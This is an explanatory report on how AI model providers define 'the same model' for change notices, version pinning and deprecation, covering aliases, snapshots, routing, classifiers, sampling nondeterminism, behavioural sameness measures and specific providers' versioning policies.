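# What counts as the same AI model for notice, version pinning and deprecation commitments

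## What is behind a model name?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and sell access to them over the internet. Customers rarely get a copy. They send a request with a model name, such as `gpt-6-astra` or `claude-opus-5-5`, and receive an answer, often knowing nothing about what produced it except that name.

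People build products, experiments and regulatory files on particular models, so providers commonly promise notice before they change a model, a fixed version to build on, and warning before they withdraw it. These promises all refer to "the model", but one name covers several components, and a provider can change most of them without changing the name.

### The path of one request

A developer's program can call a model through the provider's API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software use another. The program sends some text and a *model identifier*, the string that specifies which model should answer. Some identifiers name a *snapshot*, a fixed release that the provider says it will not alter. Others are *aliases*, which point to a snapshot and which the provider can move to a newer one. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the alias `gpt-5.6` points to `gpt-5.6-sol`.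 Aliases and snapshot identifiers can look alike. Under the scheme in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias and `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot. *Pinning* means choosing a snapshot identifier so that later releases do not replace the model in use.

The next step, *routing*, determines which model or server handles the request. A busy model runs on many machines, and Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that these may differ in hardware and software. The router can also send the request to a different model. If the requested model declines or is unavailable and a second model answers, that answer is called a *fallback*. The provider can change the routing rules or the machines at any time. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that none of the nine model developers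 and seven hosting companies they examined reveal a request's route in their API responses.

Before a request reaches the main model, it may pass through a *safety classifier*, a separate model that screens requests or answers and can block or redirect them. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the classifiers around the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells on its Azure cloud. They grade each prompt for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a four-level severity scale, and a prompt over the limit returns an error. OpenAI sorts GPT-5 requests by risk and tells developers that its enforcement criteria may change. A provider can retrain a classifier or change its threshold without changing the model identifier in the customer's code.

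The *system prompt* is the instructions that a provider or developer places before the user's text. API developers usually write their own. Software then joins the instructions, the user's text and any retrieved documents into one sequence and cuts it into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. This preparation can also change while the model name stays the same, as it did in March 2026 when OpenAI fixed a bug in the component that prepares images for GPT-5.4.

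A model's *weights* are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it turns input into output. A provider could keep the model's name while training the weights further or storing them at lower numerical precision to save memory (quantization). Anthropic has committed not to change the weights behind an existing identifier, but warns that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change.

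The weights produce a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A *sampling* step picks one token and appends it to the text, and the calculation repeats for the next token. The provider sets the defaults for this step and can refuse the customer's own settings.

Last, a classifier may check the answer. On Azure, a blocked answer usually arrives empty, with a code that marks it as filtered. If the filter is down or too slow, the answer goes through unchecked, so the same prompt to the same snapshot could fail one day and succeed the next without anyone changing anything. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes an extra automated check that can delay or withhold an answer in both the API and ChatGPT.

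The *serving stack* is the software and hardware that run the weights, including sampling and numerical precision. The *configuration* is everything that shapes an answer: weights, prompts, classifiers, routing, settings and serving stack. Abraham and Bucknall sort configuration changes into layers. Retraining and quantization belong to the model layer. Changes to prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tools and routing belong to the system layer, and differences between a chatbot and an API belong to the surface layer. They observe that governance rules apply mainly to the model layer, although many changes happen in the other layers.

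*Drift* is a change over time in the behaviour a customer gets from one identifier. A *silent update* is a change that affects behaviour but that the provider has not publicly tied to a named version and date. By that definition, an unannounced new classifier is a silent update even if the model's weights stay the same.

### Why the same model gives different answers

Drift is not easy to spot because even an unchanged model usually gives varying answers to the same prompt. The answers vary for two separate reasons.

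The first is deliberate. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the arithmetic. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability of being the next token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is a setting called temperature. In their toy example four tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 the leading token has a probability of 64%. At T = 0.5 it has 87%, and at T = 2 only 45%. The software draws a token at random in these proportions, using a generator that produces the same "random" numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. At temperature zero most systems skip the draw and take the highest-scoring token every time.

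That ought to make the output repeatable, but often it doesn't, and the second reason is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1000, because each sum rounds back down to 1000, while 1000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1010. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference in score is enough to change which one ranks first. Every later token is then based on different text, so the two answers diverge.

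The same model can answer the same prompt differently mainly because the load on the server varies, which changes the batch size, according to the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025). The company rejects an older explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, because the usual calculation contains almost no operations whose result depends on that order. *DiFR* (2025) adds that in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks for each token, the choice of sub-networks can depend on other requests in the batch, so one customer's request can affect another's answer.

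*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment that ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B, an open model, at temperature zero in five batch arrangements. Four arrangements gave identical text, but in the fifth, a batch of eight copies of the prompt, the answer differed from the 58th token onward. The result shows that batching can change a model's output, but one prompt is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

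*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) offers better evidence on frequency. Suzuki wrote 70 prompts asking whether public documents on blood glucose meters met a stated requirement, and sent each one to 14 commercial deployments (seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two routes) five times a day on two days. Twelve of the 14 changed their verdict on at least one prompt, in some cases from "Satisfied" to "Not satisfied". Much of that variation may be ordinary sampling, because eight deployments did not accept a temperature of zero, and Google's four accept the setting but it has no effect.

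The test that isolates batching used an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on Suzuki's own machine, with eight senders making requests at once. A *batch-invariant* mode makes each answer independent of the other requests in the batch. With that mode on, all 350 outputs were byte-for-byte identical to those from requests sent one at a time. With the mode off and everything else unchanged, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the verdict varied on five.

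So repeatable answers are possible, but they take longer to produce. Batch invariance lengthened Suzuki's run by 18%. *Detent* (2026) reports much larger slowdowns on multi-GPU systems, where the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs took between 1.59 and 10.3 times as long per token as normal operation. *Detent*'s new method stays within 12% of normal on average. The slowdowns from older methods probably help explain why commercial services have not made repeatability the default.

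The *noise floor* is the difference between two runs of an unchanged model, and a change has to exceed it to be evidence of drift. Measuring it can take more than one day of testing. In Suzuki's test, Google's gemini-3.8-flash returned the same verdict in all five runs on each day, but the verdict changed from the first day to the second on one prompt through one route and on two prompts through the other.

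### The API and the chat app

API developers choose an identifier and control a fair part of the configuration, while people who use ChatGPT or Claude in a browser control much less. Every conversation in Claude's apps begins with a system prompt that Anthropic wrote and, according to its *System prompts*, revises from time to time. These revisions do not affect the API. For current models, Anthropic publishes only one of the versions of the core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off.

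The app provider may also choose the model. In March 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying ChatGPT users who reach their usage limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Withdrawal from the app also follows a separate schedule. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that o3 would leave ChatGPT in 90 days and GPT-4.5 in 30, with no change to the API. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven providers that run both an API and a chatbot, and none disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using.

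Many businesses use a third route, reaching a model through a cloud company. Here, too, the same name does not guarantee the same behavior. Suzuki sent identical requests to claude-haiku-4-5 by two routes, with the same version and settings. Within a day, the full output varied on 31 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's own API and on two through Amazon's Bedrock service.

### Who relies on the three commitments

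*Notice of change* tells customers that something will soon change. *Pinning* lets them keep using the version they have tested. OpenAI, on its page for *GPT-6 Astra*, describes snapshots as a way to keep "performance and behavior" consistent. *Deprecation* is the provider's announcement that it will withdraw a model, and *retirement* is the date the model becomes unavailable. A *deprecation notice* gives customers the time between the announcement and that date.

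Developers need notice, version pinning and deprecation commitments, and they need to know exactly what each covers. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer using `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` in production could not tell whether a notice of shutdown on December 10, 2026 covered only that snapshot or also the undated `gpt-5-mini`. If it covered both, the customer would have to move to a different model rather than just switch to another identifier in the same family.

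Researchers depend on pinning because an experiment is hard to check if nobody can rerun it. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 published studies that had used OpenAI's models. Only five were fit to run, and the team fully reproduced none of them. Missing code and data can also prevent replication, so the failures can't all be attributed to the models.

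Auditors must be able to link a past decision to the system used in making it. In Suzuki's field, medical devices, companies keep such records for at least ten years, far longer than most model names have existed. Regulators treat published safety evaluations as evidence about a product, which is valid only if the evaluated system is the one on sale.

Some people have grown attached to a particular model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic accepts that retiring a model has downsides even when its successor is better, and notes that models have become closely integrated into users' lives. Most of these people use an app, where they cannot pin a version, and a deprecation notice may be the only one of the three commitments that reaches them.

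### A clinic's letters

Suppose a clinic builds a tool that turns a doctor's notes into a letter to the patient's family physician. The clinic pins a snapshot, sets the temperature to zero and checks 200 sample letters. The provider has agreed in writing to announce any new version of the model 30 days ahead, leave the snapshot's weights unchanged, and give 60 days' warning before retirement.

In March the provider tightens the self-harm threshold in its output classifier. Letters that mention an overdose start to come back empty, and the clinic's software sends a bare template instead. The provider doesn't announce the change because it hasn't released a new version of the model.

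In May the provider moves the snapshot to newer chips. The weights are identical, but the new chips round numbers differently, so in a few cases where two words are almost equally likely, the model now picks the other one. Where the notes say "consider a lower dose", the tool used to write "you may wish to consider reducing the dose", but in some letters it now writes "please reduce the dose".

In September the provider announces the retirement and begins shifting machines to the successor. The old identifier keeps working for the full 60 days, but at busy hours a fallback model writes the letters. After the retirement date the clinic switches to the successor, which writes better letters on the whole but fails 11 of the 200 samples that the old snapshot had passed. Engineers call these *negative flips*. If the clinic complains, the provider can point to a release log with no unannounced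 versions, a weights file that never changed, and an email dated 60 days before the shutdown.

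## What could "the same model" mean?

The clinic's provider could say that the model never changed before its retirement, the clinic could say that it changed three times, and both would be right because they use different criteria for "the same model". Five criteria cover most of what people mean: the same name, the same weights, the same configuration, the same behaviour, or the same lineage.

### Five criteria

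Two requests reach the same model by name if they use the same identifier, which anyone can check in their own code. Deprecation notices rely on this criterion, since they give the date on which a name stops working. But the model behind an identifier can change. Abraham and Bucknall found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the identifier `deepseek-chat` through ten releases in nineteen months. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a scorecard of developers' disclosures, set a stricter criterion, under which each version needs its own identifier and the developer must either guarantee that the version won't change or label it as one that might.

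Under the weights criterion, changing even one weight makes a new model. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, make the most careful case for this criterion. They define a model as trained parameters plus the architecture, which specifies how to compute with them. To decide whether a component belongs to the model, they ask whether the system needs it to produce answers, whether training sets it, and whether it usually stays fixed after release. Weights meet all three conditions. A system prompt can greatly affect the answers, but it isn't made of trained parameters, so they count it as part of the surrounding system, along with any database the system retrieves text from.

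Requiring identical weights is useful for version pinning. A company can check whether two sets of weights are identical by comparing their *hashes*, short strings calculated from the files that in practice differ if even one bit differs. Outsiders can do this only if they have the files or the host publishes the hashes. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each deployment with a hash of its contents, and Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other 15 companies they examined.

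The configuration criterion requires the whole configuration to stay the same, down to the server hardware. Only the provider can see all of that. It suits notice of change, because a provider could log every component it changes, but the log might be very long. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent one fixed prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names over two months. With each answer, OpenAI returned a code meant to identify the backend configuration. The number of different codes per name ranged from 37, for a dated snapshot, to 223. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the code covers, so many of these differences may be trivial. A customer notified of each one would soon stop reading the notices.

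Behavioural sameness means responding alike to the same prompts, whatever system runs under the model's name. Any customer with access can test for it, although the result is an estimate. People pin versions to get this kind of sameness, and it could also help a provider decide which changes deserve notice. Some philosophers define AI systems similarly. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes an account on which a system persists as long as people can trust it in the same ways and to the same degree, even if its physical basis changes.

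Models share a lineage if they descend from the same training run. A fine-tuned model (one trained further) belongs to its parent's lineage, but a distilled model, which learned by imitating another model's answers, doesn't belong to that model's lineage, even if the two sound alike. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a test that uses only the weights. On the paper's benchmarks, it perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants from distilled and unrelated models. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) also traces families through patterns in the weights. Only the company could run either test on a closed model.

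Some models have more than one parent, because developers can merge several models into one (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*). Lineage is also a weak basis for a deprecation commitment. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models to adopt different ideas of what "I" refers to. Under its "family" version, the self ends only when the lineage has no members left. By that rule, a provider could retire any snapshot without ending the model, as long as another member of the lineage remained.

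### Seven cases

Applied to seven common situations, the criteria give these verdicts:

| Case | Name | Weights | Configuration | Behaviour | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alias moves to new weights | Same | Different | Different | Probably different | Depends on where the new weights came from |
| The same weights run at lower numerical precision | Usually same | Different, strictly | Different | Needs a test | Same |
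| The provider writes a new system prompt | Same | Same | Different | Needs a test | Same |
| The provider makes a classifier stricter | Same | Same | Different | Different wherever it newly blocks | Same |
| Another model answers some requests | Same | Different for those requests | Different | Depends on how many requests, and on the other model | Depends on the other model |
| Another company serves the same weights | Often different | Same | Different | Needs a test | Same |
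| The provider stores the weights but no longer serves them | Stops working | Same | Nothing running | Nothing to test | Same |

The criteria don't all agree in any of the seven cases.

Lower precision is a hard case for the weights criterion because rounding changes the stored numbers, yet Cesarano and Monperrus note that people often refer to quantized copies by the original's name. Rounding can also measurably reduce accuracy on tasks that need exact arithmetic or sit close to a decision threshold. Customers often can't tell which copy they are using. Of the seven hosting companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample, only Together AI disclosed the precision at which it serves each model. Weights could count as the same if they are close enough, but someone would have to decide how close. The sensible way to decide is by the effect on answers, which means using the behaviour criterion.

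With a stricter classifier, whether the model counts as the same depends on the customer. A company that generates product descriptions may never notice the change, while the clinic gets blank letters. The weights, lineage and configuration change are the same for both customers, so only a behavioural test on each customer's own prompts can distinguish their situations.

When a second model takes over partway through a conversation, the user may still feel that they are talking to one partner. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses a proposal by the philosopher David Chalmers that would support that feeling. Chalmers identifies the individual with a "thread", a series of running instances in which each takes over the conversation from the last, so one individual can run on two sets of weights in turn. *Where is the Mind?* argues against the thread view, and the view would be of little use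 to a developer whose tests covered only the first model. But it may describe what people attached to a chatbot want to keep.

Running a model on another company's servers can change its answers even when the weights stay the same. Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not, according to Abraham and Bucknall. A company can also retire a model from its own API while the same weights remain available elsewhere. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it until September.

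Storage is the clearest case where the weights criterion differs from what customers need. A provider that retires a model but keeps its file has preserved the weights, but customers can no longer use the model.

### Defining sameness by behaviour

Because even an unchanged model's answers vary, a definition has to compare distributions of answers. Let A(x) be the probability distribution over the answers that version A gives to prompt x, and let B(x) be the same for version B. Choose a set of prompts Q and a distance d between distributions, running from 0 (identical) to 100 (nothing in common). The difference between the versions is the average distance over the set:

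D(A, B) = (1/|Q|) Σ d(A(x), B(x)), summed over every x in Q

A and B count as the same if D(A, B) ≤ ε, where ε is the tolerance. The verdict depends on all three choices.

The result depends on which prompts are tested. Suppose 4 of the clinic's 200 sample letters mention an overdose, and a stricter classifier blanks those four and affects nothing else. The average difference is 2 points, which is within a tolerance of 3. If Q contains only letters that mention an overdose, the difference is 100 points.

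The choice of distance matters as much. A common one, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of each answer. A cruder one is 100 points if the most likely answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. If the probability of answering "yes" to a yes-or-no question falls from 55% in the old version to 45% in the new one, the total variation is 10 points and the cruder distance is 100. If it falls from 95% to 60%, the total variation is 35 points and the cruder distance is 0.

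Many tests instead score answers as right or wrong, and here too the result can depend on the measure. On 100 multiple-choice questions, the old version might get 80 right and the new one 82, a gain of 2 points in accuracy. The new version might have gained six correct answers and lost four, and those four losses are called negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as a share of the answers the old version got right, which here is 4 out of 80, or 5%. This rate misses changes from one wrong answer to another, which *MUSCLE* (2024) highlights. It argues that an update that can't improve an answer should at least stay consistent with what the user expects. If five wrong answers were replaced by other wrong answers, 15 of the 100 answers changed in total. With a tolerance of 3 percentage points, the new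 version passes on accuracy but fails on both negative flips and changed answers. Accuracy is the most lenient of the three measures because gains and losses cancel out.

The tolerance has to be above the noise floor, or an unchanged model would fail. Beyond that, the right level depends on how much a mistake would harm the user. Statistical tests can estimate D from a limited number of answers, but people still have to choose Q, d and ε.

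### Small steps add up

If A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is normally the same as C. This transitivity fails when "the same" means "within a tolerance". Suppose the tolerance is 3 points and three updates each move the model's behaviour 2 points in the same direction. Every update passes when the provider compares it with the version before, but the third version is 6 points away from the original. In general, with a tolerance of ε, n updates can add up to a difference of n × ε. At 3 points each, 34 updates could leave nothing of the original behaviour. A tolerance of zero would solve the problem, but then even the clinic's move to newer chips would create a new model.

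Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this kind of slide with a manufacturer that repeatedly submitted updates to its diagnostic software for approval. An update was acceptable if neither sensitivity (the share of sick patients it catches) nor specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) fell by more than 5 points, and at least one of them improved. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. Every update was acceptable compared with its predecessor, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep".

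The comparison therefore needs a fixed baseline, and for a customer the natural baseline is the snapshot they tested. This prevents an unlimited slide but still allows sudden jumps. If one version is 3 points above the baseline and the next is 3 points below it, both can pass, yet the customer sees a change of 6 points. Feng and colleagues found a related fault in another simulation, in which the software first improved and then alternately worsened and improved. Comparing updates only with the first version did about as badly as approving everything, because software that had lost most of its gains could still match the original. They recommend comparing each update with every version approved so far. Applied to a tolerance on D, that rule means no two approved versions can differ by more than ε.

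### Weights against behaviour

The practical case for the weights criterion is strong. Comparing hashes is exact and takes little compute, and nobody has to agree on prompts, distances or tolerances. A provider can promise years ahead to keep the weights unchanged, and only has to leave the file as it is. The criterion also covers more than a behavioural test, which checks only the prompts in Q. Identical weights, run in the same way, give the same distribution of answers to every prompt, including those nobody thought to test. This matters a great deal to a safety evaluator looking for rare and dangerous answers.

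The problem is the phrase "run in the same way", since the clinic lost its overdose letters even though the weights stayed identical. Even researchers who hold a copy of the weights have this problem, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) advises them to report the software and hardware they used. Customers of a closed model also can't compute the hash, so they have to trust the provider that the weights are the same.

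Customers depend on a model's outputs. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how developers tune prompts to a model's typical behaviour, set quality thresholds based on its usual answers and design filters around its refusals. A change in any layer can disrupt that work, and a behavioural test can detect the effect even if no one knows which layer changed.

But behaviour is harder to promise. The provider would have to run the test after every change to its servers, and customers with different prompts would want different tests. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a provider that knows the test prompts could cheat by tuning a new configuration to reproduce the old answers to them. They suggest keeping some prompts secret and replacing them regularly, which makes cheating harder but also makes it harder for the provider and customer to agree on the test in advance.

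Unchanged behaviour is closer to what the customer wants, but unchanged weights are a better thing for a provider to promise. Neither guarantees the other. A quantized copy has different weights but can still pass a behavioural test, and adding a new classifier can make a service fail that test without any change to the model's weights. A provider that guarantees only the weights rules out one large cause of change, but the customer still has to watch for the others.

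### Version numbers for models

Ordinary software has a convention, *semantic versioning*, for telling users how much an update matters. Its version numbers have three parts, as in 2.4.1. The first part goes up when an update may break programs that relied on the old version, the second when it adds features without breaking anything, and the third when it only fixes bugs.

Model publishers have no such convention. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) studied 52,227 language models on the largest public model library and counted 148 naming practices. About 41% of changes to weight files did not show up in the version names or the documentation. Some owners distinguished major from minor versions, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two in six of nine categories of change,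 including architecture, training data and performance.

They trace the problem to the lack of an agreed definition of compatibility for language models. Other software comes with a contract about what it accepts and returns, so developers can tell whether an update breaks that contract. They propose recording at least an identifier, the base model, the size and the training method for each release, in separate fields rather than in its name. They also want software that would compare changes in architecture, data, performance and other properties, then suggest a version number.

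The four fields would make models much easier to trace, but they mostly describe lineage and wouldn't tell a customer whether existing prompts still work. *The AI Changelog Problem* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, bases version numbers on behaviour instead. It reserves major numbers for changes that force users to update their code or tests, such as a renamed data field, and gives minor numbers to shifts in behaviour that still pass a team's standard tests. Switching to a more capable model is a minor change under this rule. Ajibode and colleagues treat a change of base model as more significant than further training, which they would usually give a minor number. The same change of base model could therefore be version 2.0 under their scheme and 1.1 under the blog post's.

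Agreeing on a rule might not be enough either. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of research on ordinary software, reports that in Maven, a large collection of Java packages, 35.7% of minor releases and 23.8% of bug-fix releases contained at least one breaking change. Changes in behaviour were especially hard to catch, partly because automated tools struggle to distinguish faults from intended improvements. Most of what can break in a language model is its behaviour, so its version numbers would probably be less reliable than Maven's.

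Cesarano and Monperrus would rather record a system's components than grade each change to them. Programmers already use a *lockfile*, which lists the exact version of every component a program needs. An AI lockfile would pin the weights, prompts, filters and document index that a team tested together, and record which of them depend on each other. This would put the configuration criterion into writing, and it would work well for everything the team controls. It is harder to do for a hosted model, because the customer can't keep a copy of the weights and the provider decides what each name points to. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that customers of hosted models would need a negotiated contract backed by cryptographic proof of what the provider is serving.

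## What does pinning a version hold fixed?

Pinning a version keeps later releases out, but what else it holds fixed depends on the provider. Anthropic commits to fixed weights, OpenAI to consistent behaviour, and Google to models that "usually don't change". DeepSeek's customers mostly have no fixed version to choose.

### What the promises cover

Anthropic makes the most exact promise, which is not to update the "weights or configuration" of an existing model ID and to give any updated version a new ID. But on the same page it warns, as mentioned earlier, that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change. If "configuration" means everything that shapes an answer, the two statements contradict each other.

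Both can be true if Anthropic uses "configuration" to mean only the settings that belong to the snapshot itself. The router, classifiers and sampling logic would then count as infrastructure around the model. This is an inference, since Anthropic doesn't define the term, but the page does distinguish "model weights" from "serving infrastructure".

On this reading, Anthropic promises the same model but not the same answers. It says infrastructure updates occasionally cause "minor differences in observable behavior", and that such an update is the most likely cause if a model with a stable ID starts to behave unexpectedly. It sets no limit on how large these differences can be, and its page doesn't offer notice of infrastructure updates. The clinic's provider could have blanked the overdose letters without breaking a promise like this one.

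OpenAI makes a broader but less exact promise of consistent "performance and behavior". Customers want that consistency, but OpenAI doesn't specify which prompts it applies to, how to measure it or how much variation it allows, so it would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken the promise.

Just after OpenAI made its o3 model cheaper, Ted Sanders, a research manager there, wrote in a comment that Willison (2025) quotes that the weights were the same and that OpenAI had not quantized them. He said a changed model would get a new name, such as `o3-turbo-2025-06-10`. He also said that OpenAI never silently changes models in the API, with the explicit exception of `chatgpt-4o-latest`.

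OpenAI's changelog shows how much the two versions of the promise can differ. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by optimizing the software that runs it, and stated that the weights had not changed. That fits what Sanders wrote, although new serving software can alter rounding and so change some answers. On September 25 OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The models were three days old and kept their names. A customer who had tested them with images on September 23 could no longer rely on those results on September 26. The fix improved the models and may not have changed their weights, but their behaviour did not stay consistent.

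OpenAI promises much less about the step from one snapshot to the next. Its backward compatibility policy counts differences in how two snapshots respond to prompts as non-breaking changes. OpenAI gives the example of moving from `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` to `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, after which the same prompt could work differently. Under semantic versioning, a change that breaks a customer's prompts would normally raise the major version number, but under OpenAI's rule it never would.

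Google's wording is the weakest. Google recommends stable models for most production apps and says they "usually don't change", but doesn't list the exceptions. In practice, Google may change its stable models no more often than Anthropic does, but a customer who found a change could not say Google had broken a promise.

### Telling a snapshot from an alias

A date in the identifier used to be the easiest way to recognize a snapshot. Through the Claude 4.5 generation, Anthropic's full IDs ended in a date, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, and the undated names were aliases. From the 4.6 generation on, the undated ID is the snapshot. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that these IDs move to the newest version.

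The misconception comes from the old rule, which would lead a developer to take `claude-sonnet-4-6` for an alias. That mistake does little harm, because the model stays fixed anyway. A developer who learned the new rule might make the worse mistake of taking `claude-sonnet-4-5` for a snapshot and building a product on a name that can later point to a different snapshot.

Anthropic's older aliases were easier to recognize. In the Claude 3.7 period, names such as `claude-3-7-sonnet-latest` pointed to the newest snapshot, and Anthropic usually updated them within a week of a release. It recommended dated names for production and promised that snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform. That promise must have covered only the model itself, because Suzuki later found that a newer Claude model's answers varied far more through Anthropic's API than through Amazon's Bedrock.

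OpenAI has also begun to drop dates from snapshot names. Its *Deprecations* pairs older aliases with dated snapshots, such as `gpt-4` with `gpt-4-0613` and `o1` with `o1-2024-12-17`. The only snapshot OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra is `gpt-6-astra`, so a customer who wants to pin the model sends the same string as one who doesn't.

Google changed what a model name without a numeric suffix means between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. In Google's *Gemini models*, a page from 2025, `gemini-2.0-flash` is an alias and `gemini-2.0-flash-001` is the stable version. For 2.5 Flash, `gemini-2.5-flash` is itself the stable version. Google's cloud documentation from March 2026 has a table of "auto-updated aliases" and the stable versions they point to, and it lists `gemini-2.5-pro` as both. Read literally, this makes the string both a fixed version and an alias that will move when a new stable model is available.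 The conflict would matter only if Google released a second stable version of 2.5 Pro, in which case customers would have had no other string to pin the first.

The word "latest" is a clearer warning, though a version number beside it can mislead. In March 2026 OpenAI released `gpt-5.3-chat-latest`, which pointed to the GPT-5.3 Instant snapshot then used in ChatGPT. Thirteen days later OpenAI pointed it to a newer model. Its successor, `chat-latest`, has no version number, but OpenAI's changelog calls it a snapshot in the same entries that announce regular updates to the model underneath, so even the word "snapshot" doesn't guarantee that a name will keep pointing to the same model. OpenAI's *chat-latest*, the model's own page, includes the usual sentence about locking in a version but offers only `chat-latest` to lock in.

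### When an alias moves

Customers who use an alias get improvements without editing their code. But their tests stop applying whenever the alias moves to a new version, so it matters how much warning they get.

| Name | What makes it move | Notice promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's aliases for models before Claude 4.6 | A new dated snapshot of the same version | None stated |
| OpenAI's `chat-latest` | A newer model in ChatGPT | None stated |
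| Google's `gemini-flash-latest` | Any new release of that type of model | Two weeks, by email |
| An Azure deployment set to upgrade automatically | A new default version | At least two weeks |
| DeepSeek's `deepseek-flash` | A new release | None stated |

OpenAI updated `chat-latest` on May 28, June 24, August 6 and October 7, 2026. In June, OpenAI described it as pointing to the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and by August to the latest model available to ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers. In June the model accepted up to 128,000 tokens of context and wrote up to 16,384. According to the July version of OpenAI's page *Chat Latest*, those limits had risen to 400,000 and 128,000. Customers pay by the token, and the longest possible answer was now almost eight times as long. OpenAI recommends other models for production, so anyone who builds on `chat-latest` has fair warning that it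 will change, but no notice of when.

Google emails customers two weeks before it changes the model behind a "latest" alias, which it describes as "hot-swapped" with every new release. The new model can be a stable, preview or experimental release, so an app could move from a stable model to an experimental one without a change to its code. In older documentation, Google warned that it could swap one experimental model for another without notice.

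Two weeks' notice is less useful if customers can't try the new model during that time. On May 19, 2026, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash and pointed `gemini-flash-latest` to it, according to a copy of Google's changelog on the website Tech Dev Notes (2026). If the two-week rule already applied, Google must have sent the email by May 5. Customers would then have had time to switch to a stable name, but they could not have tested the released model before the alias moved.

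Microsoft turns the choice into a setting. Azure customers create a *deployment*, their own endpoint for a model, and Microsoft offers three upgrade policies for each standard deployment:

- **Upgrade when a new default version becomes available.** A deployment of GPT-4o on version 2024-08-06, for example, switches to 2024-11-20 by itself.
- **Upgrade when the current version expires.** The version stays fixed until Microsoft retires it, and then the deployment moves to the next one.
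- **Opt out of automatic upgrades.** The version stays fixed until retirement, after which the deployment returns errors.

The second and third policies hold the same thing fixed until the model is retired. Under the second, the service then continues on a model that the customer may never have tested, while under the third it stops. An online shop might prefer the untested model to an outage. The clinic would probably prefer an error, because staff notice missing letters more easily than subtly different ones.

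Microsoft's notice is also more useful than Google's. Customers can test a new version in a separate deployment as soon as it is released, and Microsoft gives them at least two weeks' notice before it becomes the default. The previous major version stays available until its retirement date, so a customer who finds a problem after the upgrade can switch back to it.

Azure has a separate *API version*, which sets the format of requests and replies, and pinning it does not pin the model. Scheduled upgrades also depend on the type of cloud. On ordinary Azure, if the new version isn't yet available in the customer's region, Microsoft makes it available there and carries out the upgrade. On Azure Government, its cloud for US public bodies, Microsoft leaves the deployment on the old version if the new one isn't available in that region and deployment type.

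It can be hard to find out afterwards when an alias moved. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked when OpenAI had redirected its aliases. Another developer listed where the aliases pointed at the time and said that OpenAI had moved some of them, including those for audio models, without announcing it. That claim comes from one customer, but a complete public history of alias moves would have answered the first developer's question.

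### One name, ten releases

`deepseek-chat` is the most extreme example of a changing alias with a public history. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists the ten releases that Abraham and Bucknall counted, from V2-0517 on May 17, 2024, to V3.2 on December 1, 2025. The longest gap between releases was five months and the shortest was one week, in September 2025.

Several of these releases changed the model a great deal. The May 2024 release raised its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 63.9% to 77.6%. In December 2024 DeepSeek replaced V2.5 with V3, a new generation, and told customers that the API "remains unchanged", which was true of how they called the model. An update three months later raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4 and changed the model's Chinese writing style. DeepSeek reports average gains, so customers can't tell from the log how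 many of their prompts stopped working.

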